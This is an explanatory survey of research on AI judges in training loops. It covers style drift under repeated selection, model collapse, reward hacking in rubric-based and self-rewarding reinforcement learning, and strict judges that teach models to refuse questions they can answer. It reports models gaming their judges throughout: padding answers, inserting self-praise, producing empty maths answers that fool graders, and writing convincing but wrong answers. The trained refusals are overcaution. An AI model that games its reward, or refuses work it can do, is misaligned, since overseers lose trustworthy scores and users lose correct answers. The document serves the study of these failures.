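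A bias of this size is hard to notice in a single round. Comparing two otherwise equal texts, the judge would pick the favoured style 52.5% of the time. An auditor would need about 3,000 such comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual significance level. The selection rule also chooses partly at random, which is equivalent to adding an error with a standard deviation of about 1.3 to every reward, 13 times the size of the bias. With many selections per round, these errors mostly cancel out, but the bias remains.

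A bias of 0.1 is not an extreme assumption, and the biases in earlier sections may be larger. If a new round of papers imitated the ones that GPT-5.5 accepted in Li and colleagues' simulated conference, GPT-5.5's higher acceptance rate for AI-written papers would add about 0.18 to the log-odds of AI-style papers. DeepSeek's acceptance rates would add 0.37. Some of the gap in acceptance rates may reflect real differences in quality, and nobody has run such a loop for 20 rounds.

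Fewer candidates slow the process down. With two candidates per choice, the log-odds moves about half as fast, and the favoured style reaches 73% after 20 rounds instead of 88%.

### Mixing in fresh data

Ferbach and colleagues also studied mixing real data with the selected outputs in each round's training data. The average of e^r still rises above its starting level. They prove a limit on how far the generator can move from the real data, but the proof requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of candidates per choice (less than a quarter for four candidates).

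Mixing in real data can help even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the image experiment that rewarded confidence, a mix of two-thirds real pictures and one-third selected ones kept the ten kinds of object about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theorem covers that mix only if the curator chooses between two candidates at a time, but the experiment kept one picture for every 20 generated.

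The guarantee is strict because it has to hold for any reward, however extreme. A mild bias is easier to contain. In the two-style example, suppose part of each round's training data is fresh text split evenly between the styles. Even a little fresh text keeps the favoured style from reaching 100%, but it takes a lot to keep the styles nearly balanced. The favoured style's share levels off at about 95% with 1% fresh text, 69% with 10%, and 52% with 50%.

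Adding fresh data limits improvement as well as bias. If the fresh text is no better than the generator's first outputs, it keeps reintroducing the kind of text that the judge correctly rejected. The fresh text also has to be free of the bias, which is hard to ensure when it comes from the web, because the web already contains a lot of model output.

### When selection still improves the work

Now suppose that half of the work in each style is sound and half is flawed. The judge adds 0.2 to the reward for sound work and 0.1 to the reward for the favoured style. The two effects multiply, so the share of sound work and the share of work in the favoured style each change as if the other difference did not exist.

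| Rounds | Sound work | Favoured style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% |
| 20 | 98% | 88% |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

Selection improves the work considerably here, while the style drifts. Over the first ten rounds, the share of sound work rises more than the share in the favoured style. Between rounds 20 and 40, the share of sound work rises by less than two percentage points, while the share in the favoured style rises by ten. The judge's average score keeps rising, so you can't tell from the score alone when the pipeline is mainly changing the work's style rather than improving its quality.

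The bias can harm quality when style and quality conflict. Suppose all the work in the favoured style is flawed and all the rest is sound. If the judge still adds 0.2 for soundness, this outweighs the 0.1 it adds for style, and sound work reaches 88% after 20 rounds. If the judge can barely detect the flaws and adds only 0.05 for soundness, the flawed work reaches 73%.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found a similar pattern in a different model of selection, where a verifier accepts only outputs close enough to what it predicts. They analysed linear regression, in which the generator is a set of estimated coefficients that can be compared with the true ones. Filtering removes some of the generator's random error, so early rounds can bring the estimates closer to the truth. But if the samples keep growing, repeated rounds bring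 the estimates to the verifier's own answer, even if it is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimates.

Repeated selection can improve an estimate and then make it worse. Suppose the generator's estimate starts 1 unit below the truth, the answer the verifier scores highest is 0.5 units above the truth, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the two. After five rounds, the estimate is almost exactly right. After 20, it is 0.48 units too high, although every round has brought it closer to the answer the verifier scores highest. If the generator had started 2 units above the truth, every round would have improved the estimate.

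Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on a model that generates handwritten digits. They first trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated best. The final model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on less data helped less, and the weakest made the generator worse.

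The best verifier in that test had learned from 60,000 real images, so it gave the generator new information. In a similar test on news summaries, the filter compared each summary with one written by a person. Neither pipeline was closed in the sense used here. An AI judge that is a copy of the generator has no such extra information, but it may still catch mistakes if checking an answer is easier than producing one.

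An imperfect selector can still help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a model trained on selected synthetic data outperformed the generator of that data once the selector scored about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect selection. Without selection, even 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from, produced a worse model.

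### Rare forms can vanish by chance

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality or variety that can occur when models learn repeatedly from model output. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024. Later studies found that keeping the original data, or adding enough real data in each round, can prevent it. Collapse can occur even without a judge that has a preference, because part of the loss is random. Each round uses only a sample of the previous round's output, and that sample may miss rare forms.

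*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates random loss from selection, but uses "drift" to mean random loss, as population geneticists do. The analysis uses n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words followed the same few words in their training text. A trigram model, for example, uses the previous two words.

If a word makes up a share p of the text and the next round contains M words drawn independently, the chance that the word disappears is (1 − p)^M. A word expected to appear once has about a 37% chance of disappearing. Its expected share doesn't change, so it is lost only by chance, but in the simplest n-gram model it can never return once lost.

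Riis ran the loop for 12 rounds on the works of three authors, with trigram models and no selection. The table shows how much of each author's vocabulary remained when the model replaced different shares of the text in each round.

| | A quarter replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 84.7% | 81.9% | 44.9% |
| Charles Darwin | 82.5% | 80.8% | 40.8% |
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 86.0% | 83.6% | 47.3% |

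Three-word sequences were more fragile, and only 17% to 21% of the original ones survived when all the text was replaced in each round. When a rare sequence disappears, the model falls back on shorter ones and its prose becomes more generic. But the loss isn't always harmful. When Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text, the same process removed many of them, along with rare but legitimate words.

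For common forms, chance usually has much less effect than selection. With 10,000 texts per round, chance alone would move the two styles' log-odds by about 0.09 over 20 rounds, while the judge's bias would move them by 2. Chance can matter more for rare forms, and a closed pipeline can lose them even when the judge is neutral. Suppose a new kind of argument appears in 5 of the 10,000 texts. If the judge is neutral towards it, it has a 63% chance of vanishing within 20 rounds. That chance rises to 88% if the judge marks it down by 0.1 in log-odds, and is still 32% if the judge marks it up by the same amount.

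### Reflecting the norm or rewarding a standard

Riis then adds selection and distinguishes two kinds of publication. In *descriptive* publication, writers may think ahead, but they publish text that follows patterns that are already common, without testing it against a standard. *Normative* publication rewards text that meets a criterion, such as a valid proof or a program that passes its tests.

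Riis calls text shallow for a model if the model's short memory is enough to predict it as well as possible, and deep if a longer memory would help, as in a proof whose last line depends on its first. Riis proves that, under descriptive publication, the only stable states are shallow ones, where looking further ahead brings no benefit. Under normative publication, deep structure can survive indefinitely if the standard requires it.

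In a small test with a five-symbol vocabulary, Riis measured how much information a short memory missed. Over 40 rounds, the missed information fell almost to zero under descriptive publication but settled above zero under normative publication.

The normative result, that a certain structure survives, follows largely from the assumption that the standard rewards only text with that structure. The theorem also doesn't require the standard to be good, because depth measures predictability, not truth or quality. An arbitrary rule that every text must end by repeating its opening sentence would also preserve long-range structure.

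This leaves open which kind of publication an AI judge produces. A judge that checks a proof is clearly normative. A judge that scores an essay also meets Riis's definition of normative, because it applies a criterion. But Wataoka and colleagues' results on perplexity suggest that a judge sometimes mostly rewards familiar text, in which case the effect may be closer to descriptive publication. Riis warns that filters on open-ended prose may reinforce patterns that people and editors already favour.

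The theorems are exact for n-gram models, and some need further assumptions, such as unlimited text or selection rules without a sharp cut-off. Riis doesn't claim that they hold for modern language models. A language model can produce a word that was missing from the latest round of training, because it learned the word earlier or can build it from parts. A theorem connects the two kinds of model by showing that any sufficiently flexible model trained to predict the next word ends up with the word probabilities of its training text. Later models would therefore inherit the changes selection has made to that text, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly this would happen or how much the models' earlier knowledge would counteract it.

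### Eight models retrained on each other's text

In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (September 2026), Liu and Han ran a test on real language models. They used eight small open models, with one to three billion parameters each, from six organizations. In each of five rounds, every model continued short passages of human text, and the researchers mixed 2,100 of the continuations into a shared pool. They then retrained every model on the whole pool, starting each time from its original weights.

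No judge chose the texts, although a simple filter removed repetitive ones. All eight models still moved in nearly the same direction. When every model supplied an equal share of the pool, the 20 most common English function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. By the last round, one model was writing phrases such as "down by elsewhere itself together alongside there upon some continent".

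The cause was the repetition penalties that the models shared. These lowered the chance of any word a model had already used in a passage, and writers repeat function words most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the rate of function words started at 302 per thousand words and rose to 339 by the fourth round. The models also started to repeat themselves, and the filter rejected about half of their output.

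The penalties resemble a shared bias, since they pushed every model in the same direction in every round. Removing them reversed the trend, which is good evidence for the theory's central claim that a small constant pressure can determine where a loop goes. But the penalties acted while the models were writing, rather than on a choice between finished texts, so the result isn't evidence about AI judges.

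The decline in function words slowed over time. Their log-odds fell by 0.38 in the first round but by only 0.07 in the fifth. Under the simplest rule, a constant pressure, they would have fallen by the same amount in every round. If the first round's pace had continued, the models would have reached 38 function words per thousand instead of 78. In a longer run, the frequency levelled off at 74 per thousand by round ten.

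One likely reason is that every model started again from its original weights, which would pull it back towards ordinary English much as fresh data would. Another is that the penalties have less effect once function words are rare. Either way, multiplying the first round's change by the number of rounds would greatly overestimate the final result.

Liu and Han mainly wanted to know what happens when one supplier dominates, so they raised the share of the pool written by Microsoft's Phi-2 from an equal 12.5% to 28%, 50% and 90%. The other models ended up no closer to Phi-2 than they did with equal shares. The main effect was to slow the drift. With Phi-2 at 90%, the models were about two and a half rounds behind those in the equal-share pool after five rounds. Delay along the same path accounted for 72% of the extra difference from the equal-share pool in one run and 64% in the other, and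 the rest was movement away from that path.

They attribute this to Phi-2 itself changing slowly when it supplied most of the pool, which left the other models learning from text that resembled an earlier stage of the process. The slowdown also depended on which model dominated. With Phi-2 at 50% of the pool, the models fell behind by 0.75 rounds in one run and 1.3 in the other, but with Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B at 50%, they didn't slow down.

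Human text also slowed the models' drift. When it made up a quarter of a pool otherwise dominated by Phi-2, the models moved 20% less over five rounds, and when it made up half, they moved 42% less. They still moved in the same direction, so human text reduced the effect of the shared setting but did not remove it.

The finding that a dominant supplier doesn't pull the others towards itself may not hold in other pipelines. Restarting from the original weights keeps a supplier's influence from building up inside the models, and Liu and Han suggest that heavier or continuous training might create that pull. The models were also small, and the researchers ran most conditions only twice.

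### When a tendency grows without a judge

Other experiments support the view that a constant preference matters more than repetition alone. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, then repeatedly trained them on their own output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect. When the training texts were documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and the writing usually became less coherent when it did. In the other trials, the trait stayed about the same or faded.

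The result changed when the researchers added a preference by training the model, in each round, to favour its latest answers over the original model's. This pushed the model in a consistent direction, and the trait then often grew from round to round while the answers remained fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly stopped the growth, so a preference is much more likely to build up when each model continues from the last one.

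Loops can do harm even without a deliberate preference. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured how unevenly models recognized the occupations of men and women from short biographies. After repeated training on synthetic text, the gap reached 14 to 20 points, depending on the method, compared with 11 to 13 for models trained on human text. The gap generally widened before scores on a broad knowledge test fell significantly, so a developer watching only those scores could have missed it. Random loss may be part of the reason, since biographies of people in occupations unusual for their gender are rarer and therefore easier to lose.

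### When people's preferences change too

All these models of selection assume that the curator's taste stays fixed. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows curators to disagree with one another, but their preferences still don't change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people choose the outputs they like, the generator learns from those choices, and people's preferences then move a little towards the generator's average output.

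If the generator learns only from selected outputs, this process can end in many different states. An output with a large enough early advantage eventually becomes the only one the generator produces, and people come to prefer it. A survey of their opinions at that point would not reveal a problem.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated preferences. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the images in each round were real, all ten kinds of object stayed about equally common, whichever preference the users started with.

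The team proves that enough real data leads to a single end point, whatever the starting preferences. But with the preference strength used in the image experiment, the guarantee would apply only if selected outputs made up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment used 10% and was still stable, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how much real data a pipeline needs.

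Choosing the real data carefully reduced how much was needed. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four kinds of object at 8% or more of the output. An even mix of real images missed this goal when it made up half of the training data, but met it at 80%. A mix weighted towards the kinds at risk of falling below 8% met it at 33%, at about two-thirds of the cost of the 80% mix.

Real people's preferences may not move as steadily as the simulated ones, and they depend on things other than model output. But if people come to like what models write, their approval becomes a weaker outside check. A blinded human grade is independent of the judge in the current round, but the grader may have learned what good writing looks like from text that similar judges selected.

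## What a model learns when an AI judge trains it

In the previous section's loops, a judge picks finished texts and the next generator imitates them. Developers more often use *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the generator slightly after each batch of scores. They call the score the *reward*. If a penalty keeps the generator close to its original version, this training aims at much the same result as the selection rule.

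### From scores to a changed model

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used a common form of reinforcement learning to train models on trivia questions. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote eight answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A judge scored every answer.
3. Software subtracted from each score the average for the eight answers to that question, then divided by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
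4. The training program changed the model's internal weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

A run had 120 steps, so the judge could score up to 30,720 answers.

Subtracting the average removes any leniency that applies equally to all eight answers. A bias that favours some answers over others remains, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose the answers are equally good, but four have a trait that earns an extra 0.1 points. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If the trait earned a full point, the advantages would be the same. Bias therefore matters most when the answers no longer differ much in quality, although in practice random error in the scores hides very small biases.

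### How the score can rise while the work gets worse

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as:

score = quality + bias + noise

Noise mostly averages out over thousands of answers, so the change in the average score is the change in quality plus the change in bias. If training raises bias by 0.4 and lowers quality by 0.1, the score rises by 0.3, and the training log shows only that total. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for a rise in score that comes from the judge's errors instead of better work.

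Noise alone in the judge's scores would waste some of the training but would not make the work worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if a score is the sum of quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, average quality rises in proportion to the score. If quality accounts for half the variance in scores, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, however strongly training selects for high scores.

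Quality can fall if the judge rewards a trait that does harm in large amounts. Detail, for example, improves an answer up to a point and then buries the useful part. Suppose an answer with an amount x of detail has quality 2x − x², and the judge adds a bias of 2x:

| Detail | Quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
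| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the answers are best in the middle row.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in an experiment. Human grades were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer) stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned to copy its preferences, and the team then optimized answers against the copies. The large model's score for the answers first rose and then fell. When the team optimized by picking the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the formula:

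R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the copy. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so doubling d from its best value would undo the whole gain. The team chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Copies did better when they were larger or were trained on more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimize when the reward comes from a given number of human comparisons.

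### Models that reward themselves

Gao and colleagues kept the reward fixed in their experiment, but Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change along with the generator by using one model for both. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written answers and examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new request and scored them out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair, which was used to make the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one.

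GPT-4 rated the model's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9% of comparisons after the first stage, and in 20.4% after two rounds of self-scoring. The model also became a slightly better judge, matching human rankings of two answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But its average answer became 2.3 times as long, and AI judges tend to rate long answers higher. The later versions also did better in the researchers' own blind comparisons, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

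Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that a model can learn to convince its judge without getting more answers right. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct, and suppressed the step-by-step reasoning that would have helped the models solve the problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of other models, drawn from three model families, accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

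The suppressed reasoning made reward hacking unusually easy in this setting. Zhou proves that the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. For a model that solves 95% of its problems, the gap is therefore at most 5 percentage points, compared with 80 points here. The risk is greatest for tasks that the generator usually gets wrong and the judge can't check.

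### Training with rubrics

For open-ended work, developers often give the judge a rubric and reward the generator for each requirement it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

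With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the requirements that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. This may be partly because real improvements became scarcer, so the judge's mistakes made up a larger share of the newly marked requirements. But the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark also fell after step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

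With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

Training with a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics gave most of their credit for including things, so the model could easily raise its score by adding material.

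All these comparisons rely on models to detect another model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar method but checks only whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows, because a constant bias in either judge can't make it grow. The method can't detect a preference that both judges share, since both scores would then rise together.

Wang and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by planting a known bias. In their June 2026 study, one judge scored answers normally and another added 0.5 points if an answer had a certain feature: particular words, a particular tone, self-praise, or a particular layout. The bonus is large, since the team counted any answer with a normal score above 0.5 as a success. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and planted one bias in each of the eight runs.

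The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The score with the bonus kept climbing, while the score without it stalled or fell. In the instruction-following runs, training without a planted bias raised the model's score on a separate test from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. The health models lost less, and two of the three that exploited a bias still did better than the original model.

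An AI-graded test can miss a decline in a model's ability to follow instructions. After one of the instruction-following models was trained with a bonus for self-praise, its score on the instruction test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge, it scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

### Which weaknesses a model finds first

The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues found that it began earlier when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. Normal training then made the feature more frequent along with everything else in those answers. Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each task.

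Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction for mistakes that judges make without anyone planting a bias. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems, all without any real solution, that some AI judges accept as correct even with the right answer in front of them. Their measure, *exposure*, is:

exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

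The expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern earns per step is the number of answers the model writes, times the share that contain the pattern, times the rate at which the pattern fools the judge. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner even though the judge is better at catching it.

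Lyu and colleagues ran this training 36 times with seven judges, and the models exploited the judge in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. When the same starting models trained on hard problems with two related judges, they exploited the more accurate one (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in one of three.

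All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. One reason is how the advantage is calculated. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each accepted answer if it accepts six. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore influences training much more when the model's honest attempts mostly fail.

To produce these failures, the researchers had to make the 14 patterns more frequent by adding examples of them to earlier training data. The original model, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, wrote one of the patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation. A pattern's frequency predicted only which weakness the model exploited first. Four runs set a frequent pattern against one that fooled the judge more often, and in three of them the model used the frequent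 pattern first but had switched to the other by the end.

### Tuning a judge to match people

A developer might try to correct the judge before training starts. Wahi did this with the judge of code quality described in the first section. He rewrote its instructions until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, the judge matched 51.9% of the full set of 54. The 54 include the original 15, so if the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The instructions may have fitted the original 15 too closely, but part of the drop may also come from the change of rater, since engineers rated only those 15.

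Four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules did not improve the match on the full set. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the match from 42.6% to 51.9% without any change to the rubric.

Wahi also saw agents adapt to their judges without retraining, through changes to their instructions alone. In a test of how well an agent explained its findings, the optimizer added words that the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

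In another case, a data error labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report wrong. Because of that one rejection, the optimizer deleted the agent's correct rules about tax clauses.

### Eleven rejected answers

Yue and Vance studied the same kind of error in reinforcement learning. Their November 2026 paper covers 814 training runs with two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they call students. Each student trained on 750 short factual questions and could answer or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" always scored half a point. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

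The main judges were five models of about the students' size. Each judge saw a question and a student's answer, but not the correct answer, and gave a probability that the student was right. With an acceptance threshold of 50%, a judge from the Qwen family accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, including many wrong ones, and the students learned to answer almost everything. To teach them to abstain, Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of answers.

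On one set of questions, 83% of Llama's answers were right before training. A judge that accepts only 35% of those answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), and its biases determine which ones it rejects.

The training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected "Rome" because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being right, and its threshold was above 98%.

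Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states. Before training, it knew 187 of them. After training, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, but to only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known. Students trained with an answer key refused to answer for 2% of the former capitals.

Llama could still name most of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

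### Editing twelve verdicts

Strictness explains part of the loss. Yue and Vance trained Llama with an answer key that also rejected some correct answers at random, so that Llama abstained about as often as it did with the strict judges. It then refused about half of the former capitals. To test whether the judge's verdicts on the 12 training answers caused the rest of the loss, they copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those 12 verdicts. The table shows how many former capitals each student knew before training but refused afterward.

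| Training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the runs sometimes differed widely (9% and 54% for Llama with none rejected). A second experiment used a more lenient list that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that the 12 verdicts, out of 750 training questions, caused the loss.

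The students applied the pattern more rigidly than the judges, almost as a rule about which questions to answer. One judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama students it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

### Why accuracy figures and a jury missed the loss

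A loss of this kind barely changes the usual measurements. Of the 750 ordinary test questions, 11 asked for a former capital that Llama could name. If Llama refused all 11, its abstention rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points and its score would fall by 0.7 points out of 100, because "I don't know" earns half credit.

Strict judges also had more effect on which questions their students refused than on how many. Across the whole test, these students refused 25.5 of every 100 questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for students whose grader rejected answers at random. Comparing only these totals would miss the harm specific to strict judges.

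The loss can start at a threshold that a developer might reasonably choose. When two of the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored almost as well as it did with a lenient judge and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused to answer about 40% of the questions about former capitals, though that share varied a lot between runs.

Yue and Vance then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different developers. This jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did. When made as strict as the single judges, however, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and its students refused 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of the questions about former capitals. The judges mostly rejected the same correct answers, so the vote preserved their shared bias. A looser jury would have rejected only two to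 four of the 12, but nobody trained a student with it.

### Errors about single answers

A judge's mistakes about single answers had much less effect on new questions. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the student often memorized that answer without learning a general rule from it. The table shows how much of an error's effect on the training questions carried over to new ones.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect on new questions |
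|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that one particular judge liked | 9% |
| Rejected the correct answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

An error spreads if the student can tell when it applies from the kind of question or the form of the answer. The arbitrary rule had no such pattern, so the student could only memorize its results. This fits the longer answers in the self-rewarding experiment, since a model can lengthen its answer to any request. If the same is true of longer work such as papers, a generator trained by an AI reviewer that marks down papers about limitations might stop writing them, even if it could still write good ones.

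Correct verdicts about single answers also did little to help students on new questions. Yue and Vance compared the trained students with untrained ones that wrote 32 answers to each new question and abstained when their answers disagreed most. Students trained with the answer key did 0.8 points worse than this simple method, and those trained by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did 0.3 points better. Training with graders that knew the right answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

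These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters giving answers of a few words. In three smaller models, the effects of judges' rejections also spread to new questions, but less strongly. The training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% in two runs with a lenient judge, so the effects of wrong verdicts may spread further under other training methods. Yue and Vance looked for similar biases in a more open-ended task, deciding whether to refuse a request. They did not train any models on it because the judges' errors were not concentrated in particular categories.

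### A model that votes on its own answers

If a grader's knowledge helps a student so little on new questions, a grader with no extra knowledge might do almost as well. To test this, Yue and Vance had each untrained student answer every training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned points. The student then trained on this key with no judge and no human labels.

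The students trained on their own votes scored 0.2 points below those trained on the real answer key, averaged over both students and three sets of questions (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The table compares several graders on the set that included the capitals. The score is out of 100, with half credit for "I don't know".

| Trained with | Score, Qwen | Score, Llama | Former capitals refused, Qwen | Former capitals refused, Llama |
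|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Student's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

This is good evidence that a nearly closed loop can help. In Zhou's experiment, models could get more reward by writing wrong answers that looked more convincing. Here, voting sets the answer key before training starts, so a model gains no reward by making a wrong answer more persuasive.

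The vote works only if agreement is a good sign of accuracy. On one set of questions, Qwen was overconfident. Even when 29 of its 32 answers to a question agreed, they were right only half the time. With the threshold at 20, it learned to answer too often and scored 3.4 points below the version trained on the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the gap, but finding the right threshold still requires a small set of questions with known answers.

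Voting also can't teach a student facts it doesn't have. It trains the student to do in one attempt roughly what it could already do by making 32 attempts and taking the most common answer. The votes all came from untrained students, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each trained student voted on the answer key for the next round. Training makes a student's answers more consistent, and after several rounds, agreement could become a weaker sign that an answer is right.

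## Rewriting papers to suit an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can shape a paper even when nobody trains a model on its scores. One model reviews the draft, another revises it in response, and the reviewer scores the new version. The paper changes to address the reviewer's criticisms, but only those the reviser can act on. Suppose a review lists a missing experiment and a vague introduction as weaknesses. A reviser that can only edit text can't run the experiment, so it rewrites the introduction. If the process keeps the highest-scoring version, it also favours versions that scored well by chance.

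### Five revisions of an essay

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, and a second copy rewrote the essay, five times in all. Three human annotators scored each version using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of one essay.

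With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only in grammar and punctuation did both people and the judge find steady improvement. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were rising by the end.

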